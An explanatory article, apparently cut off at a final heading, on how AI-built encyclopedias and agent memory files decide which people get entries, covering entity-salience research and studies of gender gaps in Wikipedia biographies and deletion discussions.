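# How AI systems decide which people matter in the knowledge records they build

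## What are AI-built knowledge records, and where do they judge a person's importance?

A knowledge record is a lasting store of facts about people and things, such as an encyclopedia, a database or a folder of working notes. Language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, now write and maintain many of these records. They decide which people in their sources get a page, which are mentioned only on someone else's page, and which are left out.

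Suppose the director of a small housing charity gives an AI assistant twenty documents (twelve sets of meeting notes and eight newspaper articles) and asks it to build a reference file. The documents mention about sixty people. The mayor, who appears in nine documents, gets a page. So does a building surveyor, because one set of notes is almost entirely about her inspection of a damaged block of flats. The mayor's deputy appears once and gets a line on the mayor's page. The notes also mention, once, a night porter who smelled the gas leak that led to the inspection, but the file leaves him out.

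The charity is fictional, but a real rule would produce this result. Hermes is an AI agent, a language model that can work on files and use tools without step-by-step direction. It comes with Nous Research's *Llm Wiki*, a set of instructions for keeping such a file. Under these instructions, the agent creates a page for anyone who appears in two or more sources or is "central to one source", but not for passing mentions.

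### Three kinds of record

The most familiar kind of knowledge record is the public encyclopedia. Volunteers write Wikipedia, while the language model Grok writes the articles in Elon Musk's rival encyclopedia, Grokipedia. Grokipedia launched on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries (an entry is a page or node that a record gives to one subject). According to *What did Elon change?* (2025), 56% of the articles in the analysis were largely derivative of English Wikipedia. This fits Musk's account in Adair's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026) that programmers told the model to work through Wikipedia's million most popular articles, adding, changing and deleting material. Grokipedia therefore took over many of Wikipedia's decisions about who deserves an article, though not evenly. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), a comparison of pages on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy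 theories, found that Grokipedia's selection leaned towards controversial pages with a lot of editing activity. Updates to Grokipedia stopped in the spring of 2026 and resumed in late September.

A language model can also write an encyclopedia from parametric knowledge alone, meaning what it can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models produce about 1.3 million articles this way.

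A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Vannevar Bush, born in, Everett). The best-known example is Wikidata, the public graph that volunteers and their software maintain alongside Wikipedia. Language models can write graphs too. Saeed and Razniewski build on GPTKB, a graph of 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities (distinct people, organisations, places or works). A language model produced all of these triples from the knowledge stored in its parameters. A person's entry in a graph is a node, and a node with only two triples records very little about them.

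Another kind of record is agent memory, the notes, pages or graph that an AI agent writes for its own later use. Many people in 2026 copied a design from *LLM Wiki*, by the AI researcher Karpathy (2026). The owner puts documents in a folder of raw sources, which the model may read but never alter. The model uses these sources to write interlinked pages, including pages for people, and revises them whenever a new source arrives. It follows a file of instructions on how to organise the pages. The owner reads the pages but rarely writes any of them.

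Some of these private records are already large. The technology journalist Casey Newton had Claude extract the people, companies and concepts from the whole archive of the newsletter Platformer. *An LLM wiki changed how I work* (Newton, 2026) reports that the result runs to more than 1,440 pages and that a script adds new stories every day. *Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory* (Jones, 2026) describes an agent that keeps pages on the speakers, sessions and topics of several conferences. Garry Tan, who heads the startup investor Y Combinator, has a much larger record. The specification for his system, *GBrain* (Tan, 2026), mentions 1,222 files on people. The project's later public description, also titled *GBrain*, puts the number at 24,585 and says the system draws on meetings, emails, tweets and voice calls.

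These kinds of record overlap in form. GBrain, for example, keeps a table of links between its pages, so it is also a kind of graph. Agent memory differs mostly in who reads it. Members of the public can complain about an omission from an encyclopedia, but an agent's memory often has only one human reader, who may not look at most of it.

### Where a person can drop out

A person can go missing from any of these records at five points: choosing sources, extracting names, creating an entry, linking, and following up (doing further work on a person, such as looking up more facts or updating the page).

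Humans usually choose the sources. Newton saves selected news stories each morning, and in Karpathy's design the owner's main job is to curate the material. Everyone the sources mention is in the candidate pool, the set of people who could have received an entry. Someone who attends no recorded meetings and doesn't email the owner may never enter the pool, however much they do.

Extraction turns text into a list of distinct people. This is difficult when a transcript misspells a name or identifies someone only as "the surveyor". When two people share a name, one of them can be left off the list. LLMpedia treats a new entity as a duplicate and merges it with an existing one if they have the same name and nothing else distinguishes them. Grokipedia has made a similar mistake with people. Adair, a journalism professor and the founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found an entry that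 combined the professor's career with that of a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002.

Written rules about importance tend to cover the decision to create an entry. There are options between a full entry and no mention at all, such as giving the deputy a line on the mayor's page. Human editors do this too. Wikipedia's notability guideline allows a topic that qualifies for its own article to be covered on a page with related topics instead.

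An entry that nothing links to is hard to find, so links matter nearly as much as the entry itself. Links can also determine who is considered for an entry. LLMpedia starts from one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and treats the links in each finished article as candidates for new articles. Its writing prompt (the instructions given to the model) sets 50 to 100 links for famous subjects and 15 to 30 for lesser-known ones. A person who worked with someone famous therefore has more than three times as many chances to become a candidate as a person who worked with someone obscure, regardless of either person's merits.

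Follow-up widens the differences among people who have entries. Tessl's *enrich*, a published copy of GBrain's instructions for researching people, sorts them into three tiers. The top tier gets deep web research and paid data services, while the bottom tier gets little more than a check of the existing record. In LLMpedia's largest run, follow-up failed for a more mechanical reason. The program reached its computing limit before pursuing the links in the articles of roughly 890,000 of its 1.06 million subjects. Nearly all of those 890,000 were four to six links away from Vannevar Bush.

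Nobody, human or machine, judged the person unimportant in that case or in the case of the merged namesakes. Anyone explaining a gap in a record has to separate such losses from actual judgments, because the remedies differ. Losses also multiply across the five points. Suppose members of one group have a 90% chance of getting past each point and members of another have an 80% chance, independently each time. About 59% of the first group and 33% of the second would end up with a linked and researched entry, so a difference that doesn't look very unfair at any single point leaves the second group little more than half as likely to get one.

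### Four meanings of "important"

When a system does judge a person's importance, it may be answering any of four questions.

One is salience, or how central the person is to a particular document, which programs can estimate from clues such as how often and how early a name occurs. A person's salience can differ from one document to another. The surveyor is central to the notes on her inspection, the only document that names her. If another set of notes had only listed her among those present, her salience there would have been close to zero.

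Notability means deserving an entry. Wikipedia judges this mainly by published coverage. Its guideline treats notability as distinct from fame, importance and popularity, which may help a person's case but aren't required. A little-known chemist with several serious published profiles can therefore qualify, while a much-loved head teacher whom no one has written about cannot.

Recognition means that the language model has learned specific facts about the person in training, so different models may recognize different people. LLMpedia depends entirely on recognition because its model has no sources to read beyond what it learned in training.

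The last question is whether an entry would be useful to the record's owner. Tan makes this the test in GBrain, where people Tan has met one-to-one or in a small group get a page and people mentioned only casually do not. The closing instruction is to create a page only if Tan would benefit from it.

The surveyor rates differently on each measure. She is highly salient in one document out of twenty. She is not notable, because no newspaper or book has covered her work. The model does not recognise her, though it may well have information about someone else with her name. She is extremely useful to the charity's director, because the flats stay closed until she signs a certificate. An assistant that selects people by notability or recognition will leave her out, while one that selects by usefulness will give her one of the fullest pages in the file. The mayor, by contrast, is well covered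 in print and probably familiar to the model, but is central to none of the notes and of little practical concern to the charity.

None of the four meanings is right for every system. Usefulness to one reader is a poor test for a public encyclopedia, and press coverage matters little for a private assistant. Problems arise when a system built for one purpose borrows terms from a system built for another. For example, the Nous Research instructions for private files call for one page per "notable" entity, but Wikipedia's sense of that word would exclude most of the people at an ordinary meeting.

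### Why the judgment is implicit

LLMpedia has the clearest example of how a word like "notable" is used to select names. After each article, a filtering prompt gives the model the names that the article linked to. The model should accept a name only if it belongs to a true named entity that is "notable enough that readers would want to learn about it". The prompt does not specify which readers, how strong their interest must be, or what evidence would show it. The model returns true or false for each name and gives no reason.

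The judgment is implicit because the instructions use a word such as "notable", "significant" or "central" without defining it, so the model relies on a meaning it learned in training. That meaning may come from Wikipedia's notability guideline, newspapers, everyday usage or some mixture, and the output doesn't show which. A new version of the model may also apply a different threshold, even if the instructions stay the same.

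Some criteria are explicit. Two people who applied "two or more sources" to the charity's documents would agree on nearly every name, and the calendar shows whether the director has met someone one-to-one. But the same rule often combines explicit and implicit tests. The Nous Research threshold combines a count of sources with the undefined phrase "central to one source". GBrain's instructions for filing articles, which the directory skills.sh carries, require a page for any author "whose thinking is worth ingesting", which leaves the whole decision to the model. In mixed rules, the countable part decides whether to include people who come up often. A model's assumptions about who matters have the most influence over people who come up once, like the surveyor and the porter, because their inclusion depends on the vague part.

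There is a sensible case for vague instructions. Karpathy presents the design as deliberately abstract, for each owner and model to adapt, and a rigid rule would also lead to mistakes. If pages were assigned by counting sources, a receptionist who appears on every attendance list would get one and the surveyor would not. Judgment lets the assistant notice the surveyor, but when it fails to notice someone, nothing in the instructions explains why.

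### Two possible harms

The more obvious harm is being left out. When a public encyclopedia omits a person, its readers and any software that relies on it find nothing about them. Omission from an agent's memory has a more immediate effect, because the owner uses the record to help make decisions. One sample query in Tan's specification is "who knows Jensen Huang?", referring to the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the answer is a ranked list of pages. A person without a page cannot be on that list, and at best is mentioned on someone else's page. An owner who uses such queries to choose whom to invite, hire or consult will keep finding people who are already in the record.

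The opposite harm is being recorded without knowing it, which raises a question of privacy as well as fairness. According to the enrichment instructions that Tessl carries, a page should read like an "intelligence dossier". The template has sections for what a person believes, what motivates them, their strengths and gaps, and whether their career is rising or declining. As safeguards, notes on someone's communication style must be labelled as observed, self-described or inferred, and confidence stays low after a single meeting. None of the procedure's seven steps includes telling the person that the page exists. People in the top tier are researched most thoroughly, so this harm grows with a person's rank, while the harm of omission falls on those whom the system ranks low or never ranks.

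Errors are also harder to catch in private files. Adair was able to find 32 mistakes in the Grokipedia entry on "Bill Adair (journalist)" because the page was public. The surveyor cannot find out whether the charity's assistant has written anything about her, or what it wrote.

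## How do programs measure who is central to a document?

Researchers have worked harder to measure salience than the other three meanings of importance. The task is to score each entity in a document by how much the document is about it. Gamon, Yano and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding Document Aboutness*, gave the definition that much later work follows. They were working on web search at Microsoft, where incidental entities were a problem. An average page in their sample contained 66 entities, and fewer than 5% of those were central to it. A story about the Syrian civil war might mention Qatar only because a meeting took place there.

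The definition assumes that a document contains enough evidence to settle who is salient in it, and that the answer is the same for every reader. It also restricts who can receive a score, because Gamon and colleagues treat something as an entity only if it has, or reasonably could have, a Wikipedia page. This screens people for a form of notability before any scoring starts. Taken strictly, it would exclude the night porter in the charity's notes.

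### One story, three rankings

Consider an invented report in a local newspaper:

> Transport minister Anne Pugh visited Kelby harbour on Monday to thank the crew of the ferry Alder, which lost power on Sunday with 84 people aboard. The captain, Colin Tranter, said he had warned the owners about the pumps in March. He warned them again in May, he said, and he still has both letters. Farida Haque, a trainee engineer, waded into the flooded engine room and restarted a pump by hand. She got the ferry moving again minutes before it would have hit the rocks. Owen Leckie, a passenger, filmed the rescue, and he said his video had passed a million views.

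A program could rank these four people by who comes first, who comes up most often, or who appears in summaries of the story. Suppose five readers each write a one-sentence summary. All five mention Haque, three mention Tranter, one mentions Pugh and nobody mentions Leckie.

| Rank | By first mention | By number of mentions | By number of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pugh | Tranter (5) | Haque (5) |
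| 2 | Tranter | Leckie (3) | Tranter (3) |
| 3 | Haque | Haque (2) | Pugh (1) |
| 4 | Leckie | Pugh (1) | Leckie (0) |

The middle ranking depends on coreference, or working out which words refer to the same person. Each full name appears once, so a program that counts only names ranks all four people equally. Tranter, the captain, ranks first only after the program links four uses of "he" to him.

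All three rankings describe the text accurately. The reporter opened with the minister and wrote the most about the captain, but the event depended on Haque. A program that ranks people by their position in the text will record this as a story about Anne Pugh.

### Where the right answers come from

To train and test a program, researchers need documents in which the salient entities are already labelled. Every way of producing those labels builds in a judgment about who matters.

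Gamon and colleagues took their training labels from the logs of a commercial search engine. For each page, they calculated the share of search clicks that came from searches for a particular entity. If 100 people reached the ferry story through a search and 60 of them had typed "Anne Pugh", Pugh would score 0.6. Haque would probably score zero, because few people would know to search for a trainee engineer. They accepted that a salient entity could score zero, though they expected this to be uncommon. Their final training set had 66,055 entity-page pairs.

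For testing, they paid people to judge 2,414 other pairs. The raters' agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.29 on popular pages and 0.25 on pages drawn at random. (A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.) Three experts then decided the final labels.

Dunietz and Gillick (2014), in *A New Entity Salience Task with Millions of Training Examples*, used librarians' judgment instead of search behaviour. Library staff at the New York Times had written abstracts for many of its articles, and an entity counted as salient if the abstract also named it. This labelled 2.2 million entities in 110,639 articles, about 14% of them as salient. As a check, two linguists rated 744 entities in 50 articles without seeing the abstracts. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.56, but their agreement with the abstract labels was only 0.36 and 0.39.

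The matching worked only on proper names. If an abstract said that "a trainee engineer" saved the ferry, Haque would be marked as not salient, even though the sentence is about her. The rule is therefore more likely to miss people whom abstract writers tend to identify by job rather than by name.

Asking people directly avoids that problem, but they often disagree. In 2016 Dojchinovski, Reddy and colleagues, in *Crowdsourced Corpus with Entity Salience Annotations*, paid raters in 15 countries to sort the entities in 128 Reuters business stories into most salient, less salient and not salient. Even after they discarded 3,530 of the 18,058 judgments as untrustworthy, agreement among the raters was only 63.66%.

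*WN-Salience* (Wu, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2020) uses the tags that volunteer Wikinews writers give their own articles. These tags are Wikinews categories, some of which are people, such as Kim Jong-un. An entity in the text counts as salient if the writer also used it as a tag. The dataset has 6,968 articles. Its weakness is that a person without a Wikinews category can never be salient. About 70% of the links in the articles, 49,556 in all, go to Wikipedia pages rather than to categories, so they can never count.

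Wu and colleagues considered the risk of missing salient entities negligible. On 243 articles that crowd workers had also rated, the tags caught 86% of the entities that the crowd considered highly salient. A later finding is less reassuring. Asgarieh, Thadani and O'Hare (2024), in *Scalable Detection of Salient Entities in News Articles*, split the test entities by whether their names had appeared in the training articles. In the New York Times data, 32.7% of the familiar names and 29.1% of the new ones had a salient label. In the Wikinews data, the figures were 46.2% and 4.4%, probably because someone new to the news doesn't yet have a category. A model trained on these tags would then learn that newcomers are almost never central to a story.

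The most careful labels come from work that returned to using summaries. *GUMsley* (Lin and Zeldes, 2024) covered unnamed entities as well as named ones, so "a trainee engineer" would count. *GUM-SAGE* (Lin and Zeldes, 2025) increased the number of summaries per document from one to five, each a single sentence of at most 380 characters. An entity's score, from 0 to 5, is the number of summaries that mention it, as in the last column of the table above. By 2026 the collection had grown to 255 documents and about 70,000 mentions, in 16 genres ranging from news to courtroom transcripts.

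Agreement on summary-based labels is above 97%, far higher than for any of the earlier methods, but this only measures whether people agree that a given summary mentions an entity. The summary's writer has already judged which entities to include, and two writers might choose differently. In the training portion, language models wrote four of the five summaries, so they made some of these judgments.

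Some independent evidence suggests that the scores reflect a real property of the text. Lin and Zeldes (2026), in *Expect the Unexpected?*, placed an entity's name in front of each sentence of its document and measured how well a small language model predicted the sentence. Names that appeared in all five summaries helped considerably more than names that appeared in none. The effect was strongest in writing that keeps to one topic and weakest in conversation, so these methods may be less reliable on meeting transcripts.

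### The clues that do most of the work

The simplest rule for news is to mark everyone in the first sentence as central. Dunietz and Gillick used this rule as their baseline, and it scored 46.2 out of 100 on F1, which measures both how many of the central entities a program finds and how many of its picks are correct. Counting mentions scored 54.1 when the program used coreference to include descriptions and pronouns, but 44.4 when it counted only repeats of the main word in a name. Their full classifier combined these counts with the position of the first mention and a few smaller clues, including words from the headline, and scored 61.6.

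Which of these clues works best depends on the documents. Because Wikinews articles are short, few people come up often in them. Wu and colleagues found that the first-sentence rule scored 50.4 on these articles, while mention counts scored only 22.7. Adding more clues to position made the results worse.

Later models learn the clues during training. In *Leveraging Contextual Information for Effective Entity Salience Detection*, Bhowmik, Ponza and colleagues (2023) used a design called a cross-encoder. The program joins the entity's name to the full text of the article and marks every mention. A modest-sized language model, fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples, processes both together and outputs a salience score between 0 and 1. The researchers compared this method with simple rules on four sets of labels. They also tried zero-shot prompting, in which they gave a general-purpose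 model a definition of salience but no examples and asked for a yes or no.

| Documents and labels | Headline or first sentence | Mention count | Cross-encoder | Zero-shot prompt (Flan-UL2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, abstracts | 52.5 | 53.6 | 82.1 | 43.5 |
| Wikinews, writers' tags | 48.7 | 46.6 | 74.8 | 45.9 |
| Wikinews, human ratings | 35.3 | 21.9 | 68.5 | 28.5 |
| New York Times, human ratings | 39.1 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 41.5 |

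The cross-encoder outscores the better of the two simple rules on every dataset, by 11 to 33 points. Its scores are lower where people rated the entities directly, although those datasets are much smaller. The margin depends on how researchers prepare the data. Asgarieh and colleagues at Yahoo reached 71.4 on the New York Times abstracts with a related design.

On the New York Times articles, a classifier built on position and frequency never marked an entity mentioned only once as salient. The cross-encoder, which can use what the sentence says about a person as well as how often the name recurs, sometimes did. But it could process only the first few hundred words of an article, and its predictions were close to random for anyone who first appeared later.

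High scores also don't carry over well from one kind of label to another. Asgarieh and colleagues' largest model scored 71.2 on Wikinews when it was trained on Wikinews, but only 52.0, barely above the first-sentence rule, when it was trained on the New York Times abstracts. The change in documents may explain part of the drop, but Asgarieh and colleagues attribute it to salience being defined differently in the two datasets. A salience model seems to learn one group's labelling habits at least as much as a general idea of what a text is about.

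### Asking a language model directly

The poor zero-shot results in the table are out of date. Flan-UL2 is an old model, and the other model Bhowmik and colleagues tried, a small version of Llama 2, answered yes for every entity. Newer models do better, though they still had trouble in the published tests from 2025.

Lin and Zeldes asked GPT-4o to list the salient entities in a document and score them from 1 to 5. Even with three worked examples, its ranking had a correlation of 0.25 with the human ranking, where 1 would be an identical order. A crude rule based on position got 0.15. The best method got 0.54 by having language models write five summaries and a second program check which entities the summaries mentioned. That method had an advantage because the human scores also came from summaries. GPT-4o was better at picking out just the entities with the top score.

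Bu, Levine and Zeldes (2025), in *DiscoTrack*, gave GPT-5 pairs of entities and asked which was more salient. It was right 54.2% of the time, close to guessing, and 67.8% of the time after seeing some examples. The pairs were hard because both entities had appeared in at least one summary, but two human annotators did better on a sample of 30. The prompt never defined "salient", and the improvement after a few examples suggests that this was part of the difficulty. The instructions for building records also leave "notable" undefined.

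Human disagreement limits what any model could achieve on this task. Gabín, Ares and Parapar (2025), in *Who Is the Story About?*, asked four professional annotators to name the organisations at the centre of 50 news stories. Agreement between two annotators averaged a kappa of 0.43. Agreement between an annotator and Llama 3.3 averaged 0.33 when the model was given two examples and 0.28 when it was given none, in which case it picked too many organisations. The study did not cover people, and the results for them could be different.

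These figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well score higher. A higher score would still mean closer agreement with the labels.

### Whose emphasis the score repeats

A good salience model reproduces the emphasis of whoever wrote the document or its summary, because salience is defined by how the author structured the text, not by what a reader needs. If a newspaper habitually opens with the minister, and its librarians do the same in their abstracts, a model is correct to rank the minister first and scores lower if it ranks the trainee engineer first.

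Prompted models may lean further in the same direction. Lin and Zeldes found that GPT-4o wrongly marked entities as salient much more often in the first half of a document than in the second. It also marked people as salient too often overall. An agent that gives a page to anyone "central to one source" therefore leaves much of the decision to whoever wrote that source. If meeting minutes list people by seniority, the order alone could affect who gets a page.

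This makes it important to know whether salience models treat some groups of people differently. None of these studies breaks down its results by gender or by where people come from. Asgarieh and colleagues say a model might wrongly associate gender and ethnicity with salience, but they did not test for it. None of the studies took a story like the one about the ferry, changed only the engineer's name, and checked whether the salience score changed.

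Researchers have paid more attention to fame, mostly as a possible clue to who is central. Dunietz and Gillick reasoned that a report on the federal budget might mention John Boehner, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, only once, but that his ties to Congress and Obama would still make him central to it. They added a measure of how closely each entity was connected to the others in the article, based on how often they had appeared together in past articles. This raised the score only from 61.6 to 62.0. Dojchinovski and colleagues tried a more direct measure of fame, using each entity's links and recorded facts in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Those clues alone scored 48.9, compared with 59.2 for clues from the document and 60.7 for both together. Prominence in Wikipedia therefore gives some indication of who is salient in a news story, but most of that information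 is already in the text.

Asgarieh and colleagues ran the closest thing to a fairness test, using about 5,400 hand-labelled news articles from after 2021. They found almost no correlation between how often an entity had appeared in the training articles and how accurately the model labelled it. This is mildly encouraging, but it covers only the articles used for fine-tuning. They could not measure the effect of the much larger body of text used to train the underlying language model. A model could also be equally accurate for famous and obscure people and still treat them unequally, if the labels themselves favour the famous.

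## Why do women and people outside the West have fewer Wikipedia biographies?

Salience is a judgment about one document, but Wikipedia's volunteers have to judge a person on everything published about them. They argue about these decisions in public, so researchers can study them in detail. The decisions also affect other records, because Grokipedia adopted many of them and language models learn from Wikipedia's articles.

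Huq and Ciampaglia traced 1,975,779 English-language Wikipedia biographies up to November 2023 and found that 19.8% were about women (*Survival of the Notable*, 2024). The share was about 15% before 2015, when a volunteer project called Women in Red began writing missing biographies. Most studies of how biographies get deleted compare women with men, so there is less evidence about people outside the West.

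### The test for people

Under Wikipedia's guideline *Notability (people)*, a person qualifies for an article if several published sources have covered them in some depth. The sources have to be reliable and independent of both the person and each other. They also have to be secondary, so the person's own memoir doesn't count. An independent 200-page biography provides strong evidence of notability, while a sentence that begins "John Smith at Big Company said" provides almost none.

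Wikipedia also has criteria for particular fields. Editors presume that anyone who has sat in a national or state legislature is notable. An artist can qualify if several notable museums hold their work, and anyone may qualify by winning a major award or having an entry in their country's standard biographical dictionary. Academics have eight criteria of their own and need to meet only one. These criteria are guides, and a person who meets none of them can still qualify through press coverage alone.

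In the ferry story, Anne Pugh, the transport minister, would almost automatically qualify for a Wikipedia biography because she has held national office. Farida Haque, the trainee engineer, would probably not qualify even after a week of headlines, because when a person is known for only one event, editors normally write about the event instead. Owen Leckie, the passenger with the video, is in much the same position as George Holliday, who filmed police officers beating Rodney King. Readers who look up Holliday are taken to the article about King.

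None of these rules mentions gender or nationality. But they favour people who have held office, won well-known awards or received press coverage, so inequality in parliaments, prizes and newspapers carries over into Wikipedia.

### From nomination to outcome

Editors apply the test most visibly when someone wants to remove an article. Speedy deletion is for clear cases, such as vandalism and duplicates, and involves no discussion. An editor can propose a deletion that others are unlikely to dispute, and the article is deleted after seven days unless someone objects. Doubtful cases go to a forum called Articles for deletion.

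On Wikipedia's articles for deletion page, one editor nominates an article and gives a reason, usually that the subject isn't notable. Other editors then argue about it, normally for at least seven days. The page lists the common outcomes, which include keeping the article, deleting it, merging its contents into another article and redirecting readers to another one. An administrator, an experienced volunteer with extra powers, closes the discussion and carries out the result. After a merge or a redirect, the person no longer has their own entry.

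The best-known case is that of the physicist Donna Strickland, which never reached a deletion discussion. Someone created an article on her in March 2014, and Tripodi (2021), in *Ms. Categorized*, reports that another editor marked it for speedy deletion within six minutes. Huq and Ciampaglia describe a draft that editors never published because they didn't consider her notable. Strickland had no article when she won a Nobel Prize in October 2018, though her two co-winners had had theirs since 2005.

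### Do editors nominate women too often?

Tripodi, a sociologist, spent hundreds of hours in 2016 and 2017 at 15 edit-a-thons, day-long events where volunteers, many of them new to Wikipedia, write articles about women. At one event, a whiteboard listed 22 scientists who had no article, and librarians had brought books and papers about them. Newcomers who had hoped to add hundreds of women spent all day on part of one article. Experienced editors told Tripodi that others often nominated the new biographies for deletion within hours, sometimes before the event ended.

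Tripodi collected the records of 22,174 biographies that editors had nominated for deletion between January 2017 and February 2020. Women's share of all biographies rose from 16.83% to 18.25% over that period, but their share of deletion nominations stayed at about a quarter or more. It was much higher in some months, such as April 2017, when women made up 16.93% of biographies and 41% of nominations.

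Editors also kept about 25% of the women's biographies nominated for deletion, compared with 17% of the men's. Tripodi counts each kept biography as a mistake by the nominator, because the discussion found the person notable. If nominators had held women and men to the same standard, they should have been wrong about both roughly equally often.

Huq and Ciampaglia later found the same pattern in English Wikipedia from 2001 to 2023, and Martini's *Notable enough?* (2023) found it in the German edition in 2020. The columns below give Tripodi's figures first, then those of the two later studies.

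| | English, 2017–2020 | English, 2001–2023 | German, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of biographies | 17–18% | 19.8% | 16.3% |
| Women's share of nominations | about 25% or more | 25.5% | 26.3% |
| Nominated women kept | 25% | 48% | 43% |
| Nominated men kept | 17% | 42% | 35% |

The keep rates in the second column are much higher partly because Huq and Ciampaglia count a discussion that ends without agreement as a keep. Their data also leave out people whose biographies were deleted and who have no Wikidata record.

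Keep rates may also differ because organised defenders raise the rate for women, which could happen even if nominators treated everyone alike. Women in Red has a bot that alerts its members when someone nominates an article from their network for deletion. One editor told Tripodi about a biography of a radio pioneer that was nominated within a couple of hours, after which she dug out more old newspapers to make the case for keeping it. An article like that may have looked weaker to the nominator than it did a week later.

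Some of Tripodi's supporting detail is also wrong, according to a critical review in the Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write. In *Gender, race and notability in deletion discussions*, XOR'easter and Bayer point out that the draft article on Lois K. Alexander Lane, a fashion designer whom Tripodi uses as an example, had two sources, not seven, and that nobody ever nominated the finished article for deletion. This doesn't affect the count of 22,174.

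### Following an article from its first day

A more serious problem is that women's biographies are newer on average, and editors scrutinize new articles most. Suppose editors ignore gender and each year nominate for deletion 10% of articles in their first year and 1% of older articles. If half of women's biographies are new and only a fifth of men's are, editors will nominate 5.5% of women's biographies and 2.8% of men's. Women's biographies would appear to face about twice the risk, purely because more of them are new.

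In the German figures, the gender gap in nominations depends on which articles are used for comparison. Women made up 16.3% of existing biographies there in 2020 but 21.5% of those created that year. Editors nominated women at about 1.8 times the rate for men relative to existing articles, but 1.3 times relative to new ones.

Huq and Ciampaglia accounted for an article's age with survival analysis, a method from medicine for studying how long it takes for something to happen to a patient. They used it to measure how long an article goes before its first nomination. The method compares articles of the same age, so it never compares a week-old biography with a ten-year-old one. Most articles had not been nominated by November 2023, but the method still uses the fact that they had gone at least that long without a nomination.

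Huq and Ciampaglia's model estimates the hazard, the rate at which articles that have survived to a given age are nominated for deletion. The hazard at age *t* is a baseline rate for that age multiplied by exp(β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …), where each X is a fact about the article and each β is the weight of that fact. The X for gender is 1 if the biography is of a woman and 0 if it is of a man. Its weight was 0.23, and exp(0.23) is about 1.26, so at any given age a woman's biography had a 26% higher rate of nomination than a man's. Differences in article age therefore explain only part of the raw gap.

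After an article is nominated for deletion, editors can delete, keep, redirect or merge it. A competing-risks model estimates a separate rate for each outcome and combines the rates into the probability of each outcome by a given day. This avoids treating a kept article as if its deletion were still pending, when that discussion can no longer end in deletion. Huq and Ciampaglia joined this model to the earlier step, so that the combined model follows an article from creation through nomination to the outcome.

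Discussions that ended in deletion took longer when the subject was a woman, even after the researchers allowed for the number of participants and messages. They read this as a sign that these cases were harder to agree on. Among biographies that were merged or redirected, about 20% of those about women ended up in an article about a man, while fewer than 2% of those about men ended up in an article about a woman. The larger number of articles about men does not fully explain this difference, which was smaller when the researchers reshuffled the destinations at random.

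Editors nominated biographies of historical figures for deletion at a rate about 80% lower than those of living people, though being a historical figure protected women less than men. One prominent member of Women in Red told Tripodi that she mostly writes about dead women because they are less likely to "get noticed".

The 26% still doesn't measure prejudice. The model included the subject's gender, whether they were alive or historical, and how old Wikipedia was when the article began, but not the subject's occupation, the quality of the sources or the writer's experience. If beginners at edit-a-thons write a larger share of women's biographies, editors may be reacting to beginners' work.

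### How much of the gap comes from deletion?

Deletion directly accounts for very little of the gap. Huq and Ciampaglia's data include 40,820 biographies that editors deleted after a discussion, 9,432 of them about women. Removing these from the total lowers women's share of biographies from 19.8% to 19.7%. The data omit many nominated articles and all speedy deletions, so the true effect could be larger, but it would have to be many times larger to explain why women have only a fifth of the biographies. In the German edition, editors deleted 1,626 biographies in 2020, while more than 50,000 new ones remained.

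According to Women in Red's page, women's share of biographies fell from 17.90% to 17.53% in one week of February 2018, which Tripodi attributes to deletions. With 1.5 million biographies on Wikipedia, that would mean deleting more than 6,000 biographies of women in a week, over half as many as Huq and Ciampaglia counted in 22 years. A change in the underlying data seems more likely.

These totals leave out the indirect effects of nominating articles for deletion. Someone has to watch each new article, find more sources and argue for keeping it. Many of the editors Tripodi interviewed avoided the deletion forum because they found it hostile. Nobody has counted the biographies that volunteers decided not to write as a result.

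Martini used the German records to test several explanations for the extra nominations. The eight most active nominators in the sample put forward women and men in equal shares, and none of the busiest administrators showed an obvious bias towards either, which counts against the explanation that a handful of hostile users were responsible. The records also gave little support to the idea that the occupations women tend to have lack clear criteria, because at least one specific criterion existed in 84% of the discussions, with no significant difference between women and men.

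Editors complained about poor sourcing in 47.9% of deletion discussions about women and 35.2% of those about men. Yet among the biographies that editors kept, 76.5% of the women's had at least one reference when they were nominated, compared with 62.5% of the men's. Martini concludes that many users are each slightly readier to doubt a woman's notability. That fits the evidence, but the study didn't judge the quality of the references and couldn't count those in deleted articles.

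### The dispute over academics

A direct test of bias would compare people who equally deserve an article. Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi attempted this in *"Too Soon" to Count?* (2023), using 843 academics whose biographies editors had nominated for deletion between 2017 and 2020. They scored each person's online presence, mainly from mentions in the news, to imitate what they call Wikipedia's search-engine test. White men whose biographies editors kept had significantly higher scores than white men whose biographies editors deleted. The researchers found no significant difference among white women, men of colour or women of colour. They concluded that online presence helps white men stay on Wikipedia but doesn't reliably help anyone else.

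In the same study, women were more likely than men to be labeled "too soon", which editors use for someone who may become notable later. The women who received the label were further along in their careers, on average, than the men who did.

XOR'easter and Bayer want the journal to retract the paper. Their most basic objection is that Wikipedia has no test of this kind. According to Wikipedia's page on search engines, a raw count of hits can never prove notability, and under the guideline for biographies, editors should avoid such counts. Editors judge academics largely by their posts and honours and by how often other researchers cite them. A news score is a poor measure of these things.

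The most serious objection is statistical. The sample included 419 white men but only 69 women of colour, and a real difference can easily fail to reach significance in a group that small. The gap in online presence between kept and deleted biographies was actually larger for women of colour than for white men. The data therefore can't support the claim that online presence matters for one group and not for the other.

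Wikipedia's "too soon" page is an informal essay, mostly about films. XOR'easter and Bayer found that Lemieux and colleagues had cut the main reason out of several comments they quoted, including one that began by saying the person failed the guideline for academics. The career scores are also flawed because they give zero to both a graduate student and a senior scientist at a company. A reader commenting under the review hoped the researchers would respond and asked the journal's editor to explain how the paper had passed peer review.

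These objections make the study weak evidence of bias, though they don't show that editors treat academics equally. An earlier study of sociologists by Adams and colleagues, which the review cites, found that editors were no more likely to delete pages about women than pages about men. The main difference was that women were less likely to have a page in the first place.

### Where the gap has reversed

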